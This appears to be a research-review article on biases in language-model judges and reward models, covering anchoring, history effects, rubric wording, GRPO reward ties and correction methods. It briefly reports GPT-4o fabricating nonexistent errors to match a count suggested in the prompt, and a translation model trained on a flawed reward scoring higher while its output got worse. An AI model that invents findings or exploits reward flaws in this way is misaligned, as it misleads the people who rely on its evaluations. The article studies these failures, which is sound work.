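If this is ordinary anchoring, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the mark more than a prior score of 3.9. The researchers checked this using GPT-4.1's token probabilities on one creative-writing task. Without a prior score in the prompt, the probability that the model's score began with a 5 was 93%, and the probability that it began with a 4 was 7%. With a prior score, the probability of a 4 rose to almost 100%, but it hardly changed whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9.

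The researchers call this a threshold-like pattern. The anchoring index would be close to zero here, even though the average mark fell by 0.64 points. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and two larger Llama models showed little change of any kind.

On a summarization task, however, GPT-4.1 did respond to the size of the number, with an anchoring index of about 0.27. The results therefore suggest two separate effects: a pull toward the earlier score and a penalty for work that has already failed.

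The experiment does not show which part of the prompt causes the penalty. The note about revision alone lowered GPT-4.1's average on the creative-writing task from 5.00 to 4.80. The full version added both an attempt number and a score, so the score alone may not explain its further effect. A prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number would help separate these effects.

Other evidence suggests that judges respond to what a number means and not just to its size. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added notes about other reviewers' opinions to answers that judges marked from 1 to 10. When the note claimed that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, Llama 3.1 8B lowered its mark by an average of 1.56 points, whereas a simple pull toward the number would have raised it. A note that 92% had found the answer helpful also lowered the mark, by about 0.46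 points, so adding such a note may make some judges harsher regardless of its content.

Using an earlier score can be reasonable, and nobody told the judges in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that the earlier scores they saw were random. The researchers note that human graders who mark inconsistently can even benefit from seeing earlier scores. But people usually ask for a second review to check the first, and a review that partly repeats the first result is a weaker check.

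### Wrong labels and warnings

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 items from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. A person had labeled each item as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and these labels served as the right answers. An older classifier had labeled about half of the items correctly.

GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's 222 errors when the prompt left out the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. For the other 219 items, the researchers replaced the classifier's correct label with a wrong one, which lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 items it had labeled correctly by itself.

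The researchers tried two remedies, instructing the judge to analyze each criterion step by step and warning it to disregard earlier scores and revision notes. The table shows GPT-4.1's average marks on one summarization task.

| Added instruction | Without a prior score | With a prior score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Analyze step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 |
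| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised the average mark given with a prior score from 3.82 to just above the pass mark, but it raised the marks given without a prior score by slightly more. The penalty for having a prior score therefore remained, although the size of that score no longer mattered. A developer who looked only at the marks given with a prior score would miss this and think the warning had worked. Step-by-step analysis made the penalty larger.

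The warning worked better on some of the campaign data. With the warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% whether or not it saw the deliberately wrong labels. But seeing the classifier's own errors still reduced GPT-4.1's correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%. Step-by-step analysis did not clearly reduce the effect in either group. Leaving the old scores and labels out of the prompt is safer wherever the system allows it.

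### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

A judge's context may also include its own earlier verdicts, because grading many items in one conversation is cheaper than starting a new one for each. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. Each question came either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

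The history changed the model's usual answer in 15.3% of the combinations of model, question and history, and in 29% of those about code. Some of these changes must be due to chance, but without a history, about 97% of the models' repeated answers agreed.

The effect was largest on questions where the model was least sure of the right answer. The average shift was 13.5 percentage points where its answers had varied most in a fresh conversation, compared with 4.1 points where it had always given the same answer. A small shift is also most likely to change whether work passes when the work is borderline. Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty.

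Temkit concludes that a history of verdicts mostly pushes models toward "no", but some of the data suggest the opposite. When two small models reviewed code in a fresh conversation, the probability of "yes" was 13% for one and 14% for the other, and it rose after every kind of history, including mostly negative ones. On Temkit's reading, mostly negative verdicts moved the same two models 36 points or more toward "no" in another test, which is impossible if the probability of "yes" started at only about 14%. The share of changed answers is the safer result because it does not depend on the direction of the shift. Temkit did not test people, who may also drift when they grade many items in a row.

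In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with real coursework. They had Grok 4.1 Fast mark 50 graduate students' reports in separate conversations and then in one continuous conversation. Their measure of agreement ignores uniform shifts in marks, and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.37 between separate marking and continuous marking in alphabetical order of file name. When Grok marked the full set of 180 reports separately several times, agreement between the results was 0.67 or higher.

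The history therefore changed the students' ranking as well as their marks. Marking the files in reverse alphabetical order gave a ranking that agreed with the first at 0.53, so a student's place could depend partly on a file name. Separate marking also looked somewhat better at picking out the reports that teaching assistants had graded low, though the difference came down to one or two reports out of about 12, judging by the percentages.

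### Marking instructions and model answers

The way the instructions present the scale can also change marks. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judges a 1 to 5 scale with a description of each score. They changed the order of the descriptions, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer. The table shows how many marks changed for two of the judges on 2,780 answers.

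| Change to the instructions | GPT-4o | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions run from 5 down to 1 | 24% | 46% |
| Descriptions in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Letters A to E | 18% | 31% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 33% |
| Reference answer with a score of 5 | 46% | 36% |

Li and colleagues set the judges to pick the most likely token each time, so chance should explain little of this. However, a slight shift in probabilities may have been enough to change some marks.

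Reversing the descriptions changed nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's marks, by an average of 1.2 points, but hardly affected how well its ranking of the answers matched people's. The correlation with human marks was 0.57 with the usual order and 0.58 with the reverse. A company comparing two chatbots by their average scores on thousands of answers might never notice the change, but it would matter to a student whose mark fell from 3 to 2.

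The reference answers had the largest effect on GPT-4o, though not all of that effect is bias. A reference answer with full marks shows the judge what good work looks like, and generally brought the judges' marks closer to people's. When the reference answer had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the work they were marking a similar score.

This looks like anchoring, but Li and colleagues generated a different reference answer to fit each score, so the score and the quality of the answer changed together. A better test would keep the reference answer the same and change only its score.

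### A suggested number of errors

Some grading starts with a count, such as the number of mistakes in an essay. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven language errors each. One prompt overstated the number of errors in the passage by two, and another understated it by two.

The error counts claimed in the two prompts differed by four. The counts from two GPT and two Claude models changed by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. If a teacher took off one mark per error, the same passage would lose over three more marks because the prompt claimed more errors. Two Gemini models had an index of about 0.05 or less, but they reported too few errors whatever the prompt claimed.

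Some models reached the suggested number by inventing errors. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one real error when given no suggested number. When told there were six, it listed the same error and added five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation.

These models may have been following instructions, since the prompt presented the number as a fact. Yang does not claim to separate this from anchoring. Either way, a count is poor evidence of a judge's skill if the judge has been given the expected answer. Telling the models the true number raised the average score for getting the count right by 0.22 on a scale of 0 to 1, but raised the average score for finding the right errors by only 0.04.

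### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Judges can also give too few of the highest and lowest marks, even when the prompt contains no misleading number. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* with a screening test for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores it from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate).

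The researchers used 597 drawings from a study of older Americans, about 100 for each score from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 0 to only 35% of the drawings that humans scored 0, and a 5 to only 22% of those that humans scored 5. Most of the others got a 1 or a 4. This problem doesn't show up in a common measure of accuracy, the share of scores within one point of the human score. That share was 92% for GPT-5 and 91% for the best image model the researchers trained for the task.

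For screening, Zhang and colleagues counted a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment.

| Rater | Impaired drawings flagged | Unimpaired drawings wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained image model | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 72% |

GPT-5's most common errors don't change who counts as impaired at this cutoff, since a drawing that gets a 1 instead of a 0 is still below it and one that gets a 4 instead of a 5 is still above it. They could matter if a clinic used the lowest score to decide who needs help first. The other three models gave many good drawings a 3 or below, so using them would send many people for unnecessary further tests.

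Zhang and colleagues argue that the models are reluctant to use extreme scores even though they can recognize extreme cases. They point out that, of the drawings GPT-5 scored 5, 26 deserved a 4 and only 22 deserved a 5. These figures could instead mean that GPT-5 couldn't tell 4s from 5s. An unsure grader will also seem to avoid the ends of a scale, because when the correct score is at an end, any error must be toward the middle.

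Showing GPT-5 five scored examples at each level raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, so part of the problem was probably where it set the boundaries between levels. Its accuracy on the worst drawings rose only from 35% to 41%.

People also tend to avoid the ends of rating scales. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this from human feedback in post-training, but they did not test this explanation. The correct scores in their study came from human raters, so the models avoided the ends more than those raters did.

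The evidence from essays is mixed. On the Brazilian essays, Sunkavalli found that the models' marks averaged 62 points above the human marks for the weakest fifth and 216 points below for the strongest. Part of this gap is statistical, because an essay is more likely to land in the top fifth if its human grader was unusually generous, so any other grader will tend to give it a lower mark.

The English essays allowed a better check because each had marks from two people. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by one person's marks and compared the models' marks with the other person's. The models were harsher on better essays in two of the four sets, showed no such pattern in a third, and were more generous to better essays in the fourth, a set of long narratives. A school would therefore have to check for these biases separately on each kind of assignment.

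## What do these biases mean for the rewards used in training?

Reinforcement learning uses scores as rewards, making a model's high-scoring answers more likely. Software can check the answer to a math problem, but for medical advice or an essay the reward usually comes from another model. A biased reward can affect everything the trained model goes on to write, not just the answer that was scored.

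### Two kinds of reward model

Some reward models learn from comparisons. People, or other models, read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a number that predicts these choices. If answers A and B get the rewards *a* and *b*, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If A has a reward of 2.3 and B has a reward of 1.3, A should win about 73% of comparisons between them. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102.3 and 101.3 would predict the same win rate.

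Developers usually build such a model by replacing a language model's last layer, which computes token probabilities, with one that outputs a single continuous value. The model never generates number tokens, so it cannot favor ones like 90, and exact ties are rare.

A reward model can still absorb the biases of whoever supplied the comparisons. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had ten models judge answers that included their own. Compared with the other judges, one model overrated its own answers by 90% and another underrated its own by 38%. A reward model trained on either judge's choices would probably learn some of that judge's preferences, though the study did not train one.

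A number inside an answer can also change the score these reward models give it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence ratings to pairs of identical answers, from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, even when the answer was poor.

The reward models may favor confidence rather than large numbers, because the prompt explained what the ratings meant. Testing them on a scale where 10 meant "a pure guess" would separate the two explanations. Either way, after ordinary reinforcement learning, versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were generally more accurate, but their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well. The mismatch shrank when Leng and colleagues first trained the reward model to prefer low confidence on bad answers.

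A model judge writes its score, often using a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. Because the written score becomes the reward, a judge's tendency to use only a few numbers directly affects the rewards used in training.

### How one rounding step becomes a large signal

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt, often eight. It then calculates an advantage for each one:

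advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect.

Subtracting the group's mean reward removes any bias that affects every answer in the group equally. A judge that marks everything two points too low produces the same advantages as an unbiased judge, unless some marks hit the bottom of the scale. The effect of an irrelevant number in the prompt should mostly cancel for the same reason. Judges also tend to give lower marks to answers shown with an old score, and this bias would not cancel if only some of the answers had one. No training run appears to have measured this.

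Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation does not remove the effect of rounding. If a judge gives all eight answers an 8, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. If seven answers get an 8 and one gets a 7, the mean is 7.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each answer scored 8 then has an advantage of +0.38, and the answer scored 7 has an advantage of −2.65.

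The invented scores below show what rounding can do to a group.

| Score before rounding | Advantage | Rounded score | Advantage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3 | +1.67 | 8 | +0.38 |
| 8.1 | +0.93 | 8 | +0.38 |
| 8.0 | +0.56 | 8 | +0.38 |
| 7.9 | +0.19 | 8 | +0.38 |
| 7.8 | −0.19 | 8 | +0.38 |
| 7.7 | −0.56 | 8 | +0.38 |
| 7.6 | −0.93 | 8 | +0.38 |
| 7.4 | −1.67 | 7 | −2.65 |

Three answers that were below average now have a positive advantage, so training reinforces them. The best answer gets no more credit than they do, and only the worst is penalized, even though it was just 0.2 points below the next one.

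Dividing by the standard deviation also gives a slightly worse answer the same penalty as a disastrous one whenever the other seven scores are equal. If the lowest answer had scored 2 instead of 7, its advantage would still be −2.65, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between that answer and the others.

According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO discards groups in which every reward is equal. Without the division, the advantages in the rounded group would be +0.125 and −0.875. DAPO would not discard this group, because its rewards are not all equal.

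Dividing rewards by a small standard deviation magnifies any differences between the answers' rewards, including noise. Training runs support this concern. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved results when the rewards were finely graded but noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

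In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case while training models to recommend films to Reddit users. They tried rewarding each film according to the share of people in the thread who had suggested it. If only one list contained any suggested film, a film named by one of 40 people earned the same advantage as one named by all 40. In one run with this reward, the model drifted so far from its starting point that training broke down. A run with a different model and a control on length went well, so the amplification is a risk but does not always make training fail.

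The same study suggests that ties can slow training. The standard method rewarded lists for matching one randomly chosen person's suggestions, and in 55% of comparisons, all eight lists got the same reward. Counting everyone's suggestions cut this to 12%, and training then took between a quarter and just over half as many steps to reach the standard method's final quality. The speedup can't all be attributed to fewer ties, because the new reward was also less random. The rewards also came from people's suggestions rather than a judge's scores, so the study doesn't show how often judges cause ties.

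### How often do judges give equal scores?

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers received the same reward while training two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge wrote an explanation and then "true" or "false". The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Between 26% and 38% of the pairs of answers tied, and in 3% to 8% of the groups of eight answers, all the rewards were equal.

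Rating each criterion from 0 to 10, instead of judging it true or false, reduced the share of tied pairs in every setting. With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, training on ratings also produced better models in seven of eight comparisons, though the average gain was only about 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1. With a weaker judge, ratings did better in only three of eight. gpt-oss-20b agreed with stronger models less on ratings than on true-or-false verdicts, so the finer rewards may have helped despite being less accurate.

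More ties did not always make training worse. When gpt-oss-20b judged Qwen3 1.7B's medical answers without explaining its verdicts, the share of groups with eight equal rewards rose from 6% to 39%. The trained model still scored about the same on two medical tests (0.262 instead of 0.261, and 0.323 instead of 0.321). A group of equal rewards mainly wastes computation, and the remaining groups may be enough to train the model. Zhang and colleagues counted ties only in the first 80 steps of one run, so the later steps may have been different.

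Some judges produce far more ties. *QUEST* (2026) describes how an agent that writes research reports was developed. When the judge gave each criterion one of three grades, about half of the reports scored close to the maximum. The developers then compared each report with one from a stronger model, but their own model lost almost every time, so the rewards fell toward zero and the reports were tied again.

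Ties matter less when the reward has another component. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzes a reward that combines a judge's score for a model's reasoning with a test of whether the solution runs successfully. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the test still separates the answers that work from those that don't, but training proceeds much as it would with the test alone.

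A longer scale does not necessarily reduce ties. Wang and colleagues had models score the two answers in each pair separately, on scales of 1 to 9 and 1 to 99. GPT-4o gave both answers the same score 17% of the time on the short scale and 20% on the long one, as one would expect from a model that uses only a few of the available numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, ties fell from 35% to 24% on the longer scale.

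Other judges use much more of the scale. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports that one judge used more than 90 different values between 0 and 100 when scoring individual criteria, and gave 100 at most 1.5% of the time. But these figures come from tens of thousands of scores, enough for even rarely used values to appear, so the number of different values doesn't show whether most scores fell on a few of them.

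No published training run appears to isolate the effect of round-number preference. In these studies, coarse scales and judges that tended to give high scores also produced ties. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to train the same model twice with the same judge, once on the judge's written scores and once on a finer-grained version of those scores.

### Scoring answers separately or together

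Judges are often, but not always, more accurate when they can compare answers. On a benchmark of answer pairs, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's written scores identified the better answer up to 85% of the time when it scored each answer separately, compared with up to 90% when it chose between them directly. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores (72%) than with direct choices (69%). Comparing two long answers may be too hard for a small model.

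*GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference for translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked pairs correctly 56% of the time when it scored each translation separately and 70% of the time when it saw the group together. On passages full of idioms and slang, its accuracy rose from 51% to 89%. Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how they count ties. Wang and colleagues gave a tie half credit, while *GRRM* gives it none if one translation is better. The stricter rule suits GRPO, which gives two answers with the same reward the same advantage.

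Comparing answers can take many more evaluations than scoring them separately. Scoring eight answers takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Ranking all eight takes only one evaluation, but the judge has to consider all eight answers together.

Rewards based on comparisons have improved trained models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward model that compared two answers. When the reward was the probability that the reward model preferred an answer to a reference, the trained model scored 35.8% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Rewarding each answer for the number of reference answers it beat, out of several, raised the score to 39.4%, and taking the majority of eight votes on each comparison raised it to 41.3%. This gain shows that rankings help, but it doesn't show that rounding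 had done harm, because the original reward was a probability rather than a written score.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a similar benefit in training image generators. They argue that reward models give similar images nearly equal scores, and that GRPO then magnifies the trivial gaps between them. Using each image's win rate against the rest of its group as the reward made training more stable and the images more faithful to their prompts. But win rates can still exaggerate small differences. If eight images are almost equally good but the judge ranks them consistently, the worst gets an advantage of −1.53 however narrowly it lost.

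### A small flaw and a severe one

A reward can rank answers correctly and still be insensitive to scale if it barely separates a small flaw from a severe one. For example, it might give six good answers an 8 but score an answer with a dangerous error only slightly below one with a small flaw.

| Judge's scores for the two flawed answers | Advantage, small flaw | Advantage, severe error |
|---|---|---|
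| 7 and 2 | −0.06 | −2.61 |
| 7 and 6 | −0.90 | −2.33 |
| 7 and 7 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

If a misplaced comma and a wrong dose get different scores, 7 and 2, training pushes about 40 times as hard against the wrong dose. If both get a 7, it pushes equally hard against each. Pass-or-fail criteria can have the same effect, because a near miss and a complete failure both score zero. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) recommends at least three grades for this reason.

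Reward models trained on comparisons have a different weakness, because the data record which answer won but not by how much. The only evidence of how serious a flaw is comes from how often answers with that flaw lose. If answers with a small flaw lose to good ones 70% of the time and answers with a severe error lose 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula implies reward gaps of about 0.8 and 4.6. If both kinds always lose to good answers, those comparisons don't show which flaw is worse.

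The closest evidence from training is the translation study, in which Yang and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 7B model with different rewards and had gpt-oss-120b score the resulting translations.

| Reward used in training | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| Judge scoring each translation separately | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
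| Bradley-Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Judge ranking the group together | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

Flaws in a reward can let a model earn higher scores as its work gets worse. The judge that scored translations separately did not penalize writing in English when the task called for another language, a severe error that the trained model often made.

Written scores alone can't explain the collapse. The Bradley-Terry model produces no written scores, yet training with it led to some of the same errors, and results on difficult English-to-Chinese passages fell from 74.3 to 66.9. The separate judge was also weak, with a ranking accuracy of 49% compared with 64% for the group judge. The experiment shows what can happen when a reward doesn't reflect a severe error, but it did not vary the severity of errors to test whether the reward changed accordingly.

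Judging answers together might also help a judge match its rewards to the severity of flaws, since Marks and Vollberg's models responded far more to the size of a sum of money when they saw several sums at once. This is untested for flaws in answers. A researcher could insert one, two, four and eight factual errors into copies of the same text and compare the rewards from a judge that sees each version alone with those from a judge that sees all four.

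## Which corrections work?

A developer who finds one of these biases can change the prompt, have the model reason for longer, or correct the number afterward. No single fix works for every bias. Averaging over a judge's possible scores can undo rounding, but it doesn't correct for an anchor that has already shifted their probabilities.

Researchers have tested few corrections on models released in 2026. The main exception is asking for several estimates at once, which Jhang tried on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tests of the 0 to 20 response scale and of LEAP, the system that judges evidence piece by piece, also included 2026 models, but the gains were small or uneven.

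### Telling the model to think, or to ignore

An early study, *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, used 12 questions from a prediction game. In one, the model guesses Sunday's temperature in Ottawa after reading last Sunday's (68°F) and a prediction from either Tom (60°F) or Sally (76°F). Lou and Sun tried four corrective instructions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the reported gaps between the models' answers by the gaps between the predictions they read gives these average anchoring indices.

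| Added instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Reason step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Reflect on the answer and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the four instructions clearly helped, and all of them left GPT-4o's index higher than before. Another player's prediction might deserve some weight, but not when the prompt includes an instruction to ignore it.

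GPT-4 did better when the prompt contained both predictions. With both Tom's and Sally's, its average answer for Ottawa was 68.5°F, compared with 68°F with neither. This worked on the eight questions where one prediction was above GPT-4's own answer and the other was below it. On the other four, GPT-4 was still far off. In one case, its answer rose from 234,700 with no prediction to about 453,500 with both.

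On every question, GPT-4's answer after reading both predictions fell between the answers it gave after reading each one alone. Both predictions still seem to have influenced the answer, but in opposite directions, so their effects canceled out. The method therefore requires numbers that are balanced around the unbiased answer, which the developer usually doesn't know.

In later work, the two reasoning models in SynAnchors had the lowest anchoring indices, which gave more reason to hope that reasoning would help. Huang and colleagues also tried several corrections on two small models without built-in reasoning. The table shows the share of questions with anchoring.

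| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 40% |
| Ask the model to think carefully | 37% | 43% |
| Supply background knowledge | 51% | 40% |
| Let the model revise its answer | 38% | 48% |
| Fine-tune on unbiased conversations | 33% | 37% |
| Have the model set a standard first, then answer | 25% | 41% |

The last correction cut the share of comparison questions on which Llama showed anchoring from 38% to 19%. But on the stray-number questions, that share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen, so the correction is at best a partial remedy.

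The reasoning models in SynAnchors were also much larger than most of the others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared models within the same family on six biases and found that the reasoning version was never less biased. Anchoring did fall on all five questions when models were asked to restate the anchor before answering, though it rose in one model, DeepSeek-V3. Five questions would all move in the same direction by chance about one time in 16, so the result is only suggestive, but the instruction is easy to try.

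Developers have some reason to choose a model trained to reason, but there is little evidence that having the same model reason more reduces anchoring. Plain instructions have also worked poorly elsewhere, as with the warnings to judges and the forecasting prompts described earlier.

### Reading the probabilities behind a score

Using the expected score changes only how the software reads the answer, not the prompt. It can distinguish between pieces of work that get the same written mark. For example, if a judge's most likely score is 7, with a probability of 55%, the expected score is 7.45 when the remaining 45% is on 8 and 6.10 when it is on 5.

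The second case also shows a weakness of averaging. The judge would never write a 6 for that essay, so the average of 6.10 hides the split in its probabilities between a good mark and a mediocre one.

*TrustJudge* has the judge score out of 100 instead of 5, then calculates the expected score and converts it back to the original scale. The researchers checked whether the judge's scores agreed with its choices when it compared the same two answers directly. The share of pairs where scores and choices disagreed fell from 23.3% to 14.9% with Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% with GPT-4o. Calculating the expected score on the original five-point scale was enough to lower Llama's figure to 17.1%.

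Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers defined a conflict. Two answers with the same score count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one of them, and whole-number scores from 1 to 5 produce many ties. The gain in accuracy was smaller. In 45% to 57% of cases on the five-point scale, depending on the judge, the expected score was closer than the written score to a human-verified score. On a 100-point scale, the range was 52% to 56%.

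Wang and colleagues also found that the expected score consistently beat the most likely score, whether the judge saw answers singly, in pairs or in lists. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found that it usually did better, although the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset. They also combined the probabilities of several judges, weighting the judges differently for each example. Across 16 tests, this raised the rank correlation by an average of 0.04 over the best single judge.

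Using the expected score helps less when a judge explains its reasoning before scoring, because the judge then tends to put most of the probability on one score. Wang and colleagues often got better results without the explanation. A judge trained to reason may also be worse before any correction. In *TrustJudge*, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 had conflicts in 59% of pairs, compared with 30% for the ordinary version. The method reduced these shares to 49% and 24%.

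*TrustJudge* also used the scores to select pairs of better and worse answers as training data. It trained one copy of each model on pairs chosen with written scores out of 5 and another on pairs chosen with expected scores out of 100. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the expected scores raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate from 20.9% to 24.2% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 15.1% to 18.8%. Adjusted for answer length, the gains were only 1.4 and 1.7 points. The experiment changed the scale and the averaging together, so it doesn't show how much harm rounding did.

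The main practical obstacle is the need for token probabilities. Averaging repeated runs can replace them, but it multiplies the computation required. None of the judges in *TrustJudge* was released in 2026.

### Correcting for favorite numbers

If an LLM judge gives too many 4s regardless of what it is grading, averaging won't help much, because the probabilities themselves are skewed toward 4. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) try to measure and remove this bias.

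They first ask the judge for a random number on the marking scale, using ten differently worded prompts, and average its probabilities. A judge with no favorites would give every number the same probability. They then adjust the judge's probabilities when it marks real work:

corrected probability of a score ∝ original probability × (even share / random-choice probability)^λ,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. They choose λ by trying ten values on examples that people have already scored.

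Suppose a judge using a scale of 1 to 5 picks 4 as its random number 80% of the time and each other number 5% of the time. An even share would be 20%. It then marks an essay with a probability of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5. With λ at 0.5:

- The weight of the 4 becomes 0.6 × (0.20/0.80)^0.5 = 0.3.
- The weight of the 5 becomes 0.4 × (0.20/0.05)^0.5 = 0.8.

After rescaling so that they add up to 1, the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73, and the expected score rises from 4.40 to 4.73.

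Asato and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the version below, the marking instructions come before the request for a random number, because a model's favorite numbers changed with the task. The figures are average rank correlations with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Task | No correction | Random-number correction | Blank-input correction |
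|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Helpfulness of an AI answer | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The largest gain was on sentence similarity, and most of it came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The other four models gained about 0.02 on average. An older method, which measures a model's bias toward certain answers by giving it an input with no content, such as "N/A", did about as well overall.

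The correction can fail because the numbers a model picks at random are not always the ones it overuses when grading. For helpfulness, most of the judges gave too many 3s, whereas the most common human score was 4. These judges seldom picked 3 at random, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

This could make the method backfire on round numbers. The small assistants described earlier almost never chose multiples of 10 when asked for a random number from 1 to 100. On a 100-point marking scale, the correction might therefore push their grades toward 70, 80 and 90. This is a guess, because Asato and colleagues tested only scales with five or six values.

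The method takes little compute to run once someone has measured the preference. It requires token probabilities and a set of scored examples (between 208 and 1,500 in these tests). Asato and colleagues did not test any of the large models from 2026.

### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang tested a version of this that works without token probabilities. The model gives five estimates, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right, and software calculates the weighted average.

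For example, GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the chance that a man described as a keen birdwatcher both drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. It gave 2% when asked for a single estimate. When asked for five, it gave values from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

The effect on anchoring depended on the model. For numbers labeled as random, the average index fell from 0.95 to 0.34 in Qwen3-8B but rose from 0.04 to 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b.

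Jhang's other experiments had equally mixed results. In one, Jhang told the models that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, which should be 100%. Asking for five estimates reduced the average error by 4.2 percentage points in Claude Sonnet 5.5 but increased it by 10.7 in gpt-oss-120b. The increase isn't very surprising, because no estimate can be above 100%, so any spread among the five lowers their average.

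Another experiment asked models to combine a base rate with new evidence. For example, if 10% of people have a condition, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 10% of healthy people, then someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having it. The models already solved these problems almost perfectly when asked for one number. Asking for five estimates raised Sonnet's error by about 1 point. Jhang confirmed no effect on two other errors: overrating the chance that two things are both true, and favoring an option because it is the default.

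A follow-up tested the request for several estimates separately from the request for weights, using Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super 120B and Spark X2.6. Some problems again combined a base rate with evidence. In others, the models had to calculate the overall success rate of two groups, with the figures given as either success rates or failure rates. The table shows average errors in percentage points, and the last column shows how much the answer changed with the wording.

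| Request | Error, base-rate problems | Error, two-group problems | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.1 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Short arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Several estimates | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Asking for weights raised the three figures by 2.8, 2.1 and 3.9 points. Ignoring the weights and taking a plain average of the same estimates changed the results by less than 0.1 points. The models must therefore have given worse estimates when they also had to supply weights, though the experiment doesn't show why.

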